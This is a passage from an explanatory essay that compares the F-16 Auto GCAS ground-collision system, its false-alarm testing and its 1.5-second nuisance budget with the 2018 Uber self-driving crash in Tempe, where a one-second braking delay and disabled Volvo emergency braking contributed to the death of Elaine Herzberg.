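The fighter-jet system Auto GCAS has been tested far more than any of these monitors, and much of that testing concerned false alarms. It is meant to prevent disoriented or unconscious pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Earlier systems gave warnings, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

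Work on automatic recovery began in the 1980s. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 NASA presentation by Skoog, reports more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight during 22 years of development, with over 40 evaluation pilots. In 1995 the system saved the test aircraft. This experience led to the order of priorities that puts preventing collisions last.

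To keep the system out of the pilot's way, engineers needed to define a needless recovery. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how they did this by having pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

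Engineers measured how much time each pilot had left before the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. From these flights they chose a limit of 1.5 s, called the nuisance budget. If Auto GCAS takes over with less than 1.5 s left, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery does not count as a nuisance. Earlier projects had used height above the ground, which works poorly because 300 m is plenty in level flight but far too little in a steep, fast dive.

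Skoog's flight-test plan has separate blocks for needless activation, first with set manoeuvres, then with freer flying, and finally as part of an assessment of normal missions. For the collision tests, crews began with a margin of at least 4 s and worked down through 3 and 2 to 1.5 s, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL Concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Flight Testing* describes the last test flight, in which the aircraft flew so low that it kicked up dirt from the desert floor, without a needless activation.

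Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, which helps explain its order of priorities. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. A system that prevents 98% of crashes when on, but is off in half of all flights, would prevent 49% of crashes overall, fewer than a system that prevents 80% and stays on. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Test pilots know the system unusually well, so ordinary pilots may weigh false alarms differently. Pilots can also choose a setting for very low flying that has smaller safety buffers and gives less protection.

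On 5 May 2016, a student pilot passed out in his F-16, and its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) recovered the aircraft while he was unconscious. When he met the test team that August, the system had saved four pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The most recent count, in Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into the ground. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more aircraft types.

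These saves are more convincing than most claims about harm avoided, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other way to survive. But a count of saves does not include needless pull-ups, missed dangers or any extra risks pilots take because they feel protected. Lyons and colleagues mention this extra risk-taking as a concern.

Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot. An alert fighter pilot is a very good main controller, so the system can wait until such a pilot would certainly have acted. A learned controller may be wrong at any time and has no comfort threshold to measure. Its designers can still measure the time left to act, but they need evidence from their own machine to decide how long the supervisor should wait before intervening.

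### The Uber crash in Tempe

Waiting can also use up all the time there is. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019. Its timeline includes these moments:

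| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | Software classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Software recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking |
| 0.2 s | 40 mph | Software starts to slow the car and sounds a warning |
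| 0 s | 39 mph | Impact |

Uber's developers had deliberately added this second without braking, which they called "action suppression", because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the danger and look for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. But the operator was looking at a phone, and the warning did not sound until the second had passed.

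A second rule limited the braking after this delay. The car would brake as hard as the software permitted only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would warn the operator and slow down gently, even if braking harder might have made the collision less severe.

The software's braking limit was 7 m/s². At 45 mph (20 m/s), a car braking at that rate needs about 29 m to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.4 s. To stop in time, the software therefore had to recognise a danger at least 1.4 s ahead, or 2.4 s ahead with the delay. It recognised this danger 1.2 s ahead. Full braking from that moment would not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph if the brakes had responded instantly.

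Slow recognition was therefore a large part of the problem. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing, and each time it reclassified Herzberg it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

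The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

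Uber and the developers of Auto GCAS both accepted later action in return for fewer false alarms. Auto GCAS counts its 1.5 s back from the last moment when a recovery still works, so waiting still leaves time to recover. Uber's one-second delay started when the software recognized the hazard, however close the collision already was. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and made the software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact.
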